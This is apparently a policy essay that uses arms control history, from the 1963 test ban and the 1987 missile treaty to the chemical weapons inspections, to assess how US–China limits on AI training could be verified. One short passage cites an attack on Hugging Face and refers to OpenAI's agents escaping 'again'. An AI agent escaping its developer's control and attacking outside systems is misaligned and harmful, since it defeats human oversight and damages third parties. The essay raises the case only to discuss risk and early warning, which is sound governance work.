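| 10% | **1.00** | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.23 | **1.28** |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.93 | **1.95** | 1.90 |
| 90% | 1.00 | **2.31** | 2.30 | 2.21 |

The country needs to be only about 12 percent sure that the rival is sincere to accept a deal with intensive monitoring. If its confidence rises from 10 to 30 percent, it therefore moves from no deal to intensive monitoring, even though it still thinks the rival is probably insincere. If its confidence falls from 90 to 70 percent, it moves from informal restraint to a lightly monitored agreement.

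Vaynman starts with a list of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. In her doctoral dissertation of the same title (2014), she tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After she allowed for other causes, both leadership changes and public unrest made an agreement more likely. The effect of upheaval on monitoring also depended on the states' earlier relationship, as she had predicted.

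Vaynman's main case is the 1987 missile treaty. That September, Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had noted Reagan's falling popularity, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks both sides' doubts made the treaty possible, though she concedes that there are few precise accounts of what Soviet leaders concluded.

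One objection is that Gorbachev's aims may have mattered more than the uncertainty he created. The Soviet Union also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, but no treaty followed, and Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, wanted different policies. Vaynman replies that other governments usually cannot tell at the time what a new leader wants. This explains why they might begin to negotiate, but perhaps not why the negotiations succeed.

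Vaynman's other cases are just as mixed. In 1999, after leadership changes in both countries, India and Pakistan signed an agreement in Lahore that relied on light measures such as notice of missile tests. Within months they were fighting around Kargil. A proposed exchange of nuclear fuel with Iran collapsed in 2009 after mass protests there, but Iran reached a nuclear agreement in 2015, two years after it elected a new president.

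Other research suggests that leadership changes can make either peace or war more likely. The World's *The leftovers* (2021) describes political scientist Robert Schub's argument that the prospect of a new leader can sometimes make peace more likely. Keeping the peace with a hostile state is expensive, and a country may be more willing to bear the cost if a friendlier leader could soon take over. The same series also covered research that links leadership changes to war.

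The United States and China would have to take Vaynman's riskier path, because each already suspects that the other would cheat on a limit. That path requires intensive monitoring, and inspectors do not yet have the tools for it. If governments develop those tools only after a political change creates an opening, they may miss the opening. Both governments have some idea of when one might come, because China's ruling party holds its next congress in 2027 and the United States elects a new president in 2028.

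### When the suspicion is justified

A hostile description of a rival is sometimes accurate. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States' rivals arm themselves to pursue hostile goals and use arms control to gain as much advantage as they can. It thinks American negotiators play this down and get poor results. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing a ban, which supports this view.

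American negotiators have also sought advantages. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations talked about stability but used nuclear talks to limit Soviet strengths, such as the number of Soviet weapons, while leaving the United States free to build on its lead in high technology. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect the same motive behind an American proposal to cap training runs while chip controls stay in place.

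A proposal made to gain an advantage can still be worth something to the other side. Soviet leaders signed nuclear agreements on terms that the Americans liked because the Soviets also expected to benefit. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that states can negotiate without trusting each other to comply, but they need a reason to think that the other side also benefits from the agreement.

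Even cheating does not have to end negotiations. The Soviet Union broke one arms agreement by developing a new missile and encrypting test data, and another by building a forbidden radar station near Krasnoyarsk. The United States still signed the 1987 missile treaty, though many Americans wanted to settle these violations first. The two governments did not deal with the violations until 1989.

An agreement can remain useful while one party is breaking it. The United States had worried since at least 2010 that Russia was violating the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed each side to fly over the other's territory. According to Egel and Vaynman, information from those flights was still critical to the US response to Russian actions in Ukraine in 2014. It was also easier to share than information from spies. A government that receives false declarations about AI training might likewise learn something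 from them by comparing them with satellite images and chip sales.

Egel and Vaynman recommend that agreements say in advance how the parties will respond to violations, so that leaving is not their only option. The 2015 agreement with Iran allowed other parties to bring back sanctions without leaving it, and Iran could regain relief by complying again. In an AI agreement, the United States could cut off a Chinese developer's access to one rented data centre after a minor violation and restore it once inspectors had resolved the problem. This process would be far too slow for a secret training run close to completion.

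Past conduct can also show that a rival is reckless without showing that it is dishonest. Chinese officials could fairly cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that American developers take too many risks. But OpenAI did not plan the attack, and it published a report on what happened. China would therefore have good reason to ask for an early warning if OpenAI's agents escape again, but little reason to demand proof that OpenAI had meant well.

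### How a rival can prove that it is sincere

If an insincere government would make the same friendly offer as a sincere one, the offer can't distinguish them, so the sincere government needs a costly signal. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that such a signal must be risky enough to deter a government that plans to exploit the other side, but not so risky that a sincere government is afraid to send it.

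In the earlier example, an offer raised the chance of sincerity from 20 to 43 percent. Suppose a government instead takes a step that 60 percent of sincere rivals would take but only 5 percent of insincere ones. Of 100 rivals, 12 sincere and 4 insincere ones would take it, so the chance of sincerity rises to 75 percent. This one step raises the chance above the two-thirds needed in the stag hunt, though many sincere governments would not dare to take it.

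Kydd uses Gorbachev's concessions as his main example. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men without waiting for the West to do the same. The cut was smaller than the one Dulles dismissed in 1956, and the Soviet economy was in trouble both times. But Gorbachev also promised to withdraw tanks and assault units from Eastern Europe, which reduced the Soviet ability to launch a surprise attack. A government planning to attack would have kept those forces in place.

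An AI signal should likewise give up something useful for cheating. For example, if China let inspectors register the chips in its largest data centre, it would find it harder to use that site for a secret run. Chinese leaders might fear that the United States would see this as weakness and make new demands. They could reduce that risk by starting with one building and saying in advance what they would do next if the United States reciprocated.

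The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a longer sequence of this kind, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a small concession, explains that it is meant to reduce tension and invites the rival to respond in its own way. The government then carries out the concession on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. The concession should be easy to check and leave the country able to defend itself. If the rival responds well, the next step can be larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the government resists firmly but keeps the offer open.

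Announcing a concession in advance makes it harder for a rival to dismiss it as an accident or a sign of weakness. A series of steps can also build confidence. If each step is as informative as the offer in the earlier example, the chance that the side taking them is sincere rises from 20 percent to 43 percent after one step, 69 percent after two and 87 percent after three.

These figures rest on the overly optimistic assumption that each step is independent evidence. A patient deceiver that has taken one step that gives up little will probably take another, so later steps should give up more. President John F. Kennedy tried something similar in 1963, and some researchers see Gorbachev's policy as a larger version of Osgood's plan. But much else changed at the same time in both cases, so neither is a controlled test of the approach.

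The United States could begin by announcing that for three months it would notify China before every American training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. This would reveal something about American plans but would not slow any developer down. If China declared its own runs in return, the United States could again let Chinese companies rent chips, but only in one data centre that both sides monitor. Either government could stop after any step. Neither would have to decide beforehand whether the other was reckless or misunderstood, because each step would produce some evidence about that.

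## How did Washington and Moscow come to accept nuclear inspections?

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged friendly steps of this kind in the summer of 1963, and within two months they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests, the only kind that a country could not monitor well enough from outside. The two governments took another 24 years to agree to let each other's officials into their missile bases.

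### Three inspections or seven?

In July 1958 scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether instruments could detect secret nuclear tests. After seven weeks they agreed on the design of a network with 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and about ten on ships. They expected it to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, less than a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb, and to identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more. But 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions, and inspectors would have to visit those sites to rule out a test.

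Treaty negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing at about the same time, without a signed agreement or inspections.

The scientists' agreement soon broke down. They had based their conclusions about underground tests largely on a single American explosion in Nevada in 1957. Recordings of further American underground tests in October 1958 showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the conference had assumed. When the American delegates presented these results in January 1959, the Soviet delegates suspected them of looking for an excuse to back out. The physicist Albert Latter also calculated that exploding a bomb inside a large enough cavity could weaken its signal 300-fold, so 30 kilotons would look like 100 tons. Negotiators could have the same problem if they based an AI treaty on power-sensor experiments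 that used a single chip.

The informal halt to testing lasted almost three years. It ended on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that included the largest bomb ever exploded. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not begin a full series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. The halt gave an advantage to the country that secretly prepared to resume testing, and an AI pause without monitoring could similarly favor a country that secretly prepared for its end.

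From 1960 on, much of the dispute was about how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year.

| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Mid-1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The gap between three and seven inspections mattered less than the quality of the seismometers. Suppose the Soviet Union hid one test a year among 100 suspicious events, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Seven inspections would find the test 7 percent of the time, and three would find it 3 percent. If better seismometers cut the list to 20 events, three inspections would find it 15 percent of the time, about twice as often as seven inspections with the longer list. Rivals arguing over how many data centres to inspect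 might likewise gain more from better sensors than from a few extra visits.

Khrushchev believed he had already met the American terms. He wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and the United States kept asking for at least seven. Khrushchev felt cheated, since he had persuaded reluctant colleagues to accept three. Kennedy could not easily go lower because he needed two-thirds of the Senate to vote for the treaty. Daley notes that the two governments also disagreed about how inspections would work and about the treaty's wording, so agreeing on a number would not have settled everything.

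### Did friendly gestures produce the 1963 treaty?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and both leaders wrote afterwards that they wanted a test ban. Fear of war may have made them keener to agree, but six months later the talks were still deadlocked over inspections.

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to rethink their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming Western radio broadcasts. Khrushchev said his country would stop making strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out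 underground tests.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that gestures like these produced the thaw. In his view, each small step reduced suspicion and made the next one easier, much as Osgood had predicted. Etzioni conceded that both sides gave up little by taking these steps. The United States had just finished a large series of tests and needed time to study the results, and the Soviet Union would probably have cut bomber production anyway.

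The order of events only partly supports Etzioni. Khrushchev had agreed to receive the American and British negotiators two days before the speech, so the speech did not cause the talks. The terms weren't new either. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and the United States and Britain had offered almost the final treaty in August 1962, but the Soviet Union had refused both times. Khrushchev had another reason to change his mind in 1963, because he was quarrelling openly with China, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow for bitter party talks that July.

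The gestures probably made it easier for both leaders to sign, and they may have influenced the timing. But they did not persuade Moscow to accept more inspections or Washington to accept fewer, so the part of the ban that depended on inspections failed. For AI, this suggests that goodwill might help governments reach an agreement that each can check alone, but may not be enough for one that requires access to data centres.

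Once the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, they finished it in ten days. Each country could detect atmospheric tests by itself because fallout drifts across borders, where aircraft and ground stations can collect it. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not stop the arms race. The United States alone carried out roughly 700 more tests underground. France and China did not sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

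Kennedy also had to win over his military leaders. In return for their support, he promised to keep testing underground, maintain the weapons laboratories and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. That readiness would leave the United States better prepared for another sudden series of Soviet tests than it had been in 1961. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

### Counting missiles from space

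In the 1960s both countries learned to count each other's missile silos with spy satellites, which made it possible to limit missiles without inspectors. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the political push for the first agreements to a secret letter that President Lyndon Johnson sent the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Johnson wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him to build defences against Soviet missiles, along with more American missiles to get through any Soviet defences. If he built them, Moscow would feel forced to do the same, and both countries would spend enormous sums without becoming much safer.

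In May 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting each to two sites for defence against ballistic missiles. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines. Strong defences would have given a country more reason to strike first, because it could then shoot down most of its weakened enemy's remaining missiles.

Both agreements relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment and not to hide its weapons deliberately. The Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane in 1960, but in 1972 it formally accepted that American satellites would photograph its missile bases. The agreements also set up a joint commission where either government could raise suspicious findings.

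The agreements counted launchers because satellites could see them. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and neither agreement limited that number. Between 1970 and 1975 the United States deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, which gave it 1,100 more warheads than single-warhead missiles would have, with no more launchers. In 1970 it had proposed banning such missiles, but with the kind of inspections Moscow had always refused. The Soviet Union proposed a ban that required no inspections and would have let it keep testing its own. Better algorithms could undermine a limit on AI chips in much the same way.

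*The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the missile defence treaty lasted because it served three aims. Some supporters wanted fewer weapons, some wanted to remove reasons to strike first, and others wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. They did not have to agree on which aim mattered most.

The treaty still brought demands for more military spending in the United States. Perkovich notes that American military leaders usually want money for other weapons before they will support arms control. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the government was using the missile talks to push Congress into heavy extra spending. The treaty also did not last as long as its monitoring system. The United States withdrew in 2002, although Russia was complying, because it wanted to build defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea.

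### How seismologists prepared the ground

Satellites were little help in measuring underground explosions. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The dispute was partly about geology. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so a bomb of the same size looks bigger on distant instruments.

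Small differences in magnitude cause large errors in estimated energy. The magnitude of an explosion rises by roughly 0.8 each time its energy increases tenfold. If the rock at the Soviet site adds 0.35 to the magnitude, an analyst who relies on Nevada data will overestimate the energy by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.8), or about 2.7. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of about 410.

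In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from Western, communist and neutral countries. Its members worked out how countries could record earthquakes and explosions in the same way, share the data and analyse it together, but they did not negotiate a treaty. In a trial in 1984, 37 countries exchanged mainly summary measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings, and a third, which began in 1995, became a prototype for the monitoring system in the 1996 test-ban treaty.

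The seismologists made progress even in years when governments were not negotiating a full test ban. The 1996 test ban treaty still has not entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway and has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, but the Reagan administration refused to do the same, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental organisation, reached an agreement on seismic monitoring with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By July, American seismologists were recording at a station about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site.

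The station could not prove that a test ban was verifiable. It had no Soviet tests to record at first, and when testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments during explosions. But the scientists learned how quiet the ground was and how well it carried weak signals, which they needed to estimate the smallest test they could detect. The project also showed that Soviet leaders would let foreigners with sensitive equipment work near a military site. Its main Soviet organiser, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, advised Gorbachev on science.

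In 1988 the two governments ran a joint experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans preferred to measure with a cable buried near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. An extra device blocked the part of the signal that might have revealed the bomb's design. Both sides also recorded the explosions with seismometers, so they could compare distant readings with measurements taken at the site.

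This work helped settle the rules for checking the 1974 treaty, which entered into force in 1990. Either country could then take its own measurements at the site of any test the other expected to exceed 50 kilotons. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial on AI, in which each side trained a small, harmless model while the other tried to measure the computing from outside.

### Why Moscow let inspectors in

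The 1987 missile treaty began with an American proposal that few people expected Moscow to accept. In November 1981, Reagan suggested that both countries give up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of these, while the American ones had not yet arrived in Europe. According to Perkovich, Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle promoted the proposal partly because Congress was more willing to pay for new weapons if the government seemed to be pursuing arms control.

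By 1987 the Soviet Union had more to gain from an agreement. The United States had deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet commanders feared these could destroy important targets within minutes. Getting them removed was worth giving up a larger number of Soviet missiles. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons, and he no longer accepted his generals' reasons for keeping inspectors out.

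Moscow first accepted inspections of its military exercises, which were less sensitive than its missiles. At a conference in Stockholm in September 1986, it agreed that other European countries, the United States and Canada could inspect the exercises at short notice, and that it could not refuse a request. When Soviet negotiators then accepted thorough inspections of missile sites as well, the American government had to decide whether it could accept the inspections it had itself demanded.

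The United States could not accept inspections anywhere and at any time, because they would have exposed secret American programmes and given Soviet officials access to private factories and to bases in Britain, West Germany and other allied countries. It therefore narrowed its demands in August 1987.

A change in the treaty's terms had made this safer. Until July, the two sides had planned to keep 100 warheads each on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors would have had to count mobile missiles and prove there was no 101st warhead. When Gorbachev agreed to give up the last 100, a single photograph of a forbidden missile became enough to prove a violation. The ban also covered flight tests, so any secret missiles would have become less reliable over time. A complete ban can therefore be easier to verify than a limit, even though both sides give up more. The same benefit would be harder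 to get for AI, because a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It covered ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. By the deadline of June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles.

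| Missiles destroyed | Range of 1,000 to 5,500 km | Range of 500 to 1,000 km | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| Both | 1,566 | 1,126 | 2,692 |

Crews burned, blew up, crushed or cut up the missiles while inspectors from the other country watched. The treaty let each country remove the nuclear warheads first and keep them.

Inspectors began by comparing each side's list of missiles with what they found at the bases. For the next 13 years, each side could make surprise visits, 20 a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, for a total of 185. Once inspectors named a site, the host had nine hours to take them there. Each side also kept inspectors permanently outside one factory in the other country, the Americans at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile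 whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans could measure and scan large shipments as they left.

Satellite monitoring and on-site inspections complemented each other. Until the two countries agreed on a further treaty, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open garage roofs at certain bases and move its permitted missiles outside. The United States could then check by satellite that no banned missiles were among them.

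These inspection rights covered only the sites on an agreed list. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had missiles of a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had transferred them before the treaty took effect and had not declared them. An AI agreement whose inspectors visited only declared data centres would have the same weakness, and a country could easily use chips in an ally's territory.

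Russia later broke the treaty by deploying a forbidden missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Perkovich suggests that, as the military balance changed, Russia may have come to see the treaty as unfair. The treaty bound only two countries, and several of Russia's neighbours, including China, were free to build the missiles that Russia had given up. He does not excuse the cheating, but he argues that governments may need to adjust a treaty when it begins to favour one side. AI capabilities are changing much faster than missile forces did, so an AI treaty would probably need such adjustments sooner.

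### From 18 inspections a year to none

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited the number of deployed warheads, which the 1972 agreements could not do. Each country could deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspectors could choose a missile at random and count the objects on its nose, which the host country covered to hide their design. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

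The treaty allowed each country 18 inspections a year. The two sides used these visits to check each other's data, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Associated Press (2026) reports that the visits stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine.

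Better technology could not have solved this problem, because the inspection methods had worked for years. The treaty's limits stayed in place after the inspections stopped. Russia promised to keep observing the limits, and both countries could still watch each other's missile bases from space. A pledge not to interfere with satellites can therefore be useful even in an agreement that provides for inspectors.

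New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Trump at first called this a good idea but that his government never formally replied. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi also reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. On the day New START expired, Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

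The American government's two main complaints about New START were that it did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and did not include China. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would stay within its limits as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits. With no treaty in force, neither country has to tell the other how many warheads it has added.

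### Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met together for the first time. In a joint statement they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They did not promise to limit any weapons. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

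Reagan and Gorbachev first used the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, two years before they signed their treaty. The leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The sentence alone is therefore poor evidence that negotiations will follow. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) adds that the five have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without any tangible result on arms control.

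China's main objection to limits is that its arsenal is much smaller. In January 2026 it had about 620 warheads, compared with 5,042 in the United States and 5,420 in Russia, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates cited in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. In October the Chinese foreign ministry said it would be neither fair nor reasonable to bring China into disarmament talks. A freeze at current levels would leave the United States with about eight times as many warheads as China. Equal limits would avoid this, but only if the United States made very large cuts or China was allowed to build many more weapons.

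Trump told Fox News before the meeting that China had offered to stop expanding its arsenal if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. China is not known to have confirmed this. Trump said such a cut was "a hard thing" for him to do. Even after it, the United States would have about 3,000 warheads, almost five times as many as China.

China also has a military reason to keep the number and location of its nuclear weapons secret, because a small force is more likely to survive an attack if the enemy does not know where to aim. This transparency-security trade-off is worse for the weaker side. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) maintains that openness about intentions and policies matters most today, and offers China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. But other governments cannot verify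 such a promise in advance, and American officials are unlikely to accept it in place of numbers.

China may also be waiting until it is stronger. Clarke (2025) suggests that it might consider arms control with the United States only after reaching at least parity. By the institute's estimates, China added about 20 warheads last year and about 100 in each of the two years before that. Even at 100 a year, it would need 44 years to match today's American total, though it could much sooner match the number of warheads the United States has ready for use.

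An American offer of deep cuts would help to show whether China wants fairness or is waiting for parity. If China still refused to negotiate, its argument about unequal arsenals would look like an excuse. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But the foreign ministry had repeated it only five weeks earlier, so the omission is a weak sign of change.

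The Chinese argument would be less convincing for AI models, since the best Chinese models are thought to be only months behind the American ones. It would be stronger for chips, because if both countries agreed not to add more, the United States would keep its larger supply of the best chips, and China would have much the same complaint as it has about warheads.

The United States, Russia and China could still agree on warnings before they agree on limits. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* recommends that they notify one another before test-launching missiles. Russia already has separate agreements to do so with the United States and with China, and China voluntarily notified the United States before test launches in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a centre staffed day and night, as the United States and Russia have done. On 11 September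 2001, the American centre assured the Kremlin that Russia was not the reason US forces had gone on alert.

A more ambitious option is for the United States, Russia and China all to observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably stay below that number even if it put a missile in every launcher it has, so the limit would constrain it little at first. Without inspections, though, the arrangement could become unstable as China approached the limit.

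Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi proposed regular high-level meetings and a crisis communication system among the three powers. On 25 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats from the three countries would continue the work begun in Shenzhen and might discuss nuclear risks again, according to Life.ru. No date is known for the promised dialogue.

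## Why do chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons none?

Inspectors can recognise a missile factory when they find one, but most chemical and biological equipment also has ordinary uses. A pesticide plant could make nerve agent with some changes. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres pose a similar problem.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Since it took effect in 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has sent inspectors to military and civilian sites. The convention has 193 members, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* by TASS, the Russian state news agency. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has almost as many members but has never had inspectors.

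### What chemical inspectors check

Each member of the chemical treaty declares any chemical weapons it has, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. The treaty sorts the most important of these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and for industry.

| Group | Example | Civilian use | When inspectors may make routine visits |
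|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | At any declared production site; a country may hold one tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | Above 10 tonnes a year for most chemicals |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Above 200 tonnes a year |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many | Many | Above 200 tonnes a year |

The production threshold for declaring a plant is lower than the threshold for routine inspections. For example, a government must declare a plant that makes 150 tonnes of phosgene a year, but inspectors won't routinely visit it.

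A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice of a visit that can last four days. Plants in the last two groups get five days' notice of a visit that normally lasts one day. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's equipment and records, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can analyse samples with an instrument that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty, which keeps the rest of the company's recipe confidential.

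Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of roughly 5,000 that were open to inspection. Inspectors therefore visited an average site about once in 20 years, and riskier ones more often. These visits probably deter a company from misusing a declared plant, but they offer little protection against a secret one.

The treaty's clearest success is the destruction of declared weapons. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that eight countries had declared. Russia finished destroying its 40,000 tonnes in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its nearly 28,000 tonnes in July 2023. Both missed the final 2012 deadline. Members also destroyed or converted all 97 declared production facilities.

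### Inspections that a country cannot refuse

If a member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

The accused country can still protect secrets unrelated to compliance under inspection rules called managed access. Its staff can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and switch off computers. They can also limit a chemical test to showing whether banned substances are present. In a large complex, the country can let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. But if it blocks access to part of a site, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in some other way that the part contains no violation.

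The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can take up to 108 hours more to let them into the site, which gives it about five days to hide evidence. Inspectors can secure the exits for part of this time, and traces of chemicals are hard to remove completely. A similar delay would be far more damaging for AI. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, and the operator could copy the model elsewhere before inspectors entered the building. Managed access to a large data centre would therefore need sensors already recording when inspectors requested entry.

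### Rehearsals and an industry that wanted a treaty

In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a US draft treaty that would allow challenge inspections of government sites at very short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in August 1987. As with missile inspections, American officials then had to worry that inspectors would learn secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

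British officials began rehearsing challenge inspections at their own military sites in the late 1980s. One team tried to find evidence of chemical weapons while the hosts tried to protect their other secrets. The rehearsals showed that hosts could usually satisfy inspectors without showing them everything, and they became the basis for managed access. The final treaty gave hosts more time and control than the American proposal of 1984 had.

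More than a dozen countries also held trial inspections at chemical plants. These trials let negotiators test which records inspectors needed and how long a visit took, and let companies see what they would have to reveal. American and Chinese officials could hold similar trials at their own data centres without admitting foreign inspectors. Each country could have one team hide an undeclared training run and another try to find it, then publish what the inspectors had needed to see.

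Chemical companies helped write the rules as well. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries supported a complete ban and agreed to work with governments on it. The companies had reason to fear for their reputation, because Iraq had used Western equipment and ingredients to make the gas it used against Iran and its own Kurdish population. They also wanted clear rules on secrecy and an alternative to ever tighter export controls.

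The Chemical Weapons Convention also gave chemical companies a commercial reason to support it. From 2000, its members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. The American chemical industry's trade association warned that the industry could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The industry's support helped the treaty pass the Senate in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, despite strong conservative opposition. The next year, Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow.

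### What the chemical treaty has failed to stop

No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection. One reason may be that an accuser risks embarrassment even if it is probably right. If a government is 70 percent sure that a site is hiding weapons, and inspectors would find them half the time if they were there, the inspection has only a 35 percent chance of finding them. A request can also expose an intelligence source, and each year without a request makes the first one seem more hostile. The 1987 missile treaty avoided this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of surprise visits, so that asking for one was not an accusation. An AI agreement could include a similar quota.

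The Syrian government joined the treaty and then lied to inspectors. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried them out of the country by mid-2014. But inspectors found gaps in the declaration, and chemical attacks continued. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out several of them, including a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Using chlorine as a weapon is illegal, but the treaty's schedules do not list it because it is so common in industry.

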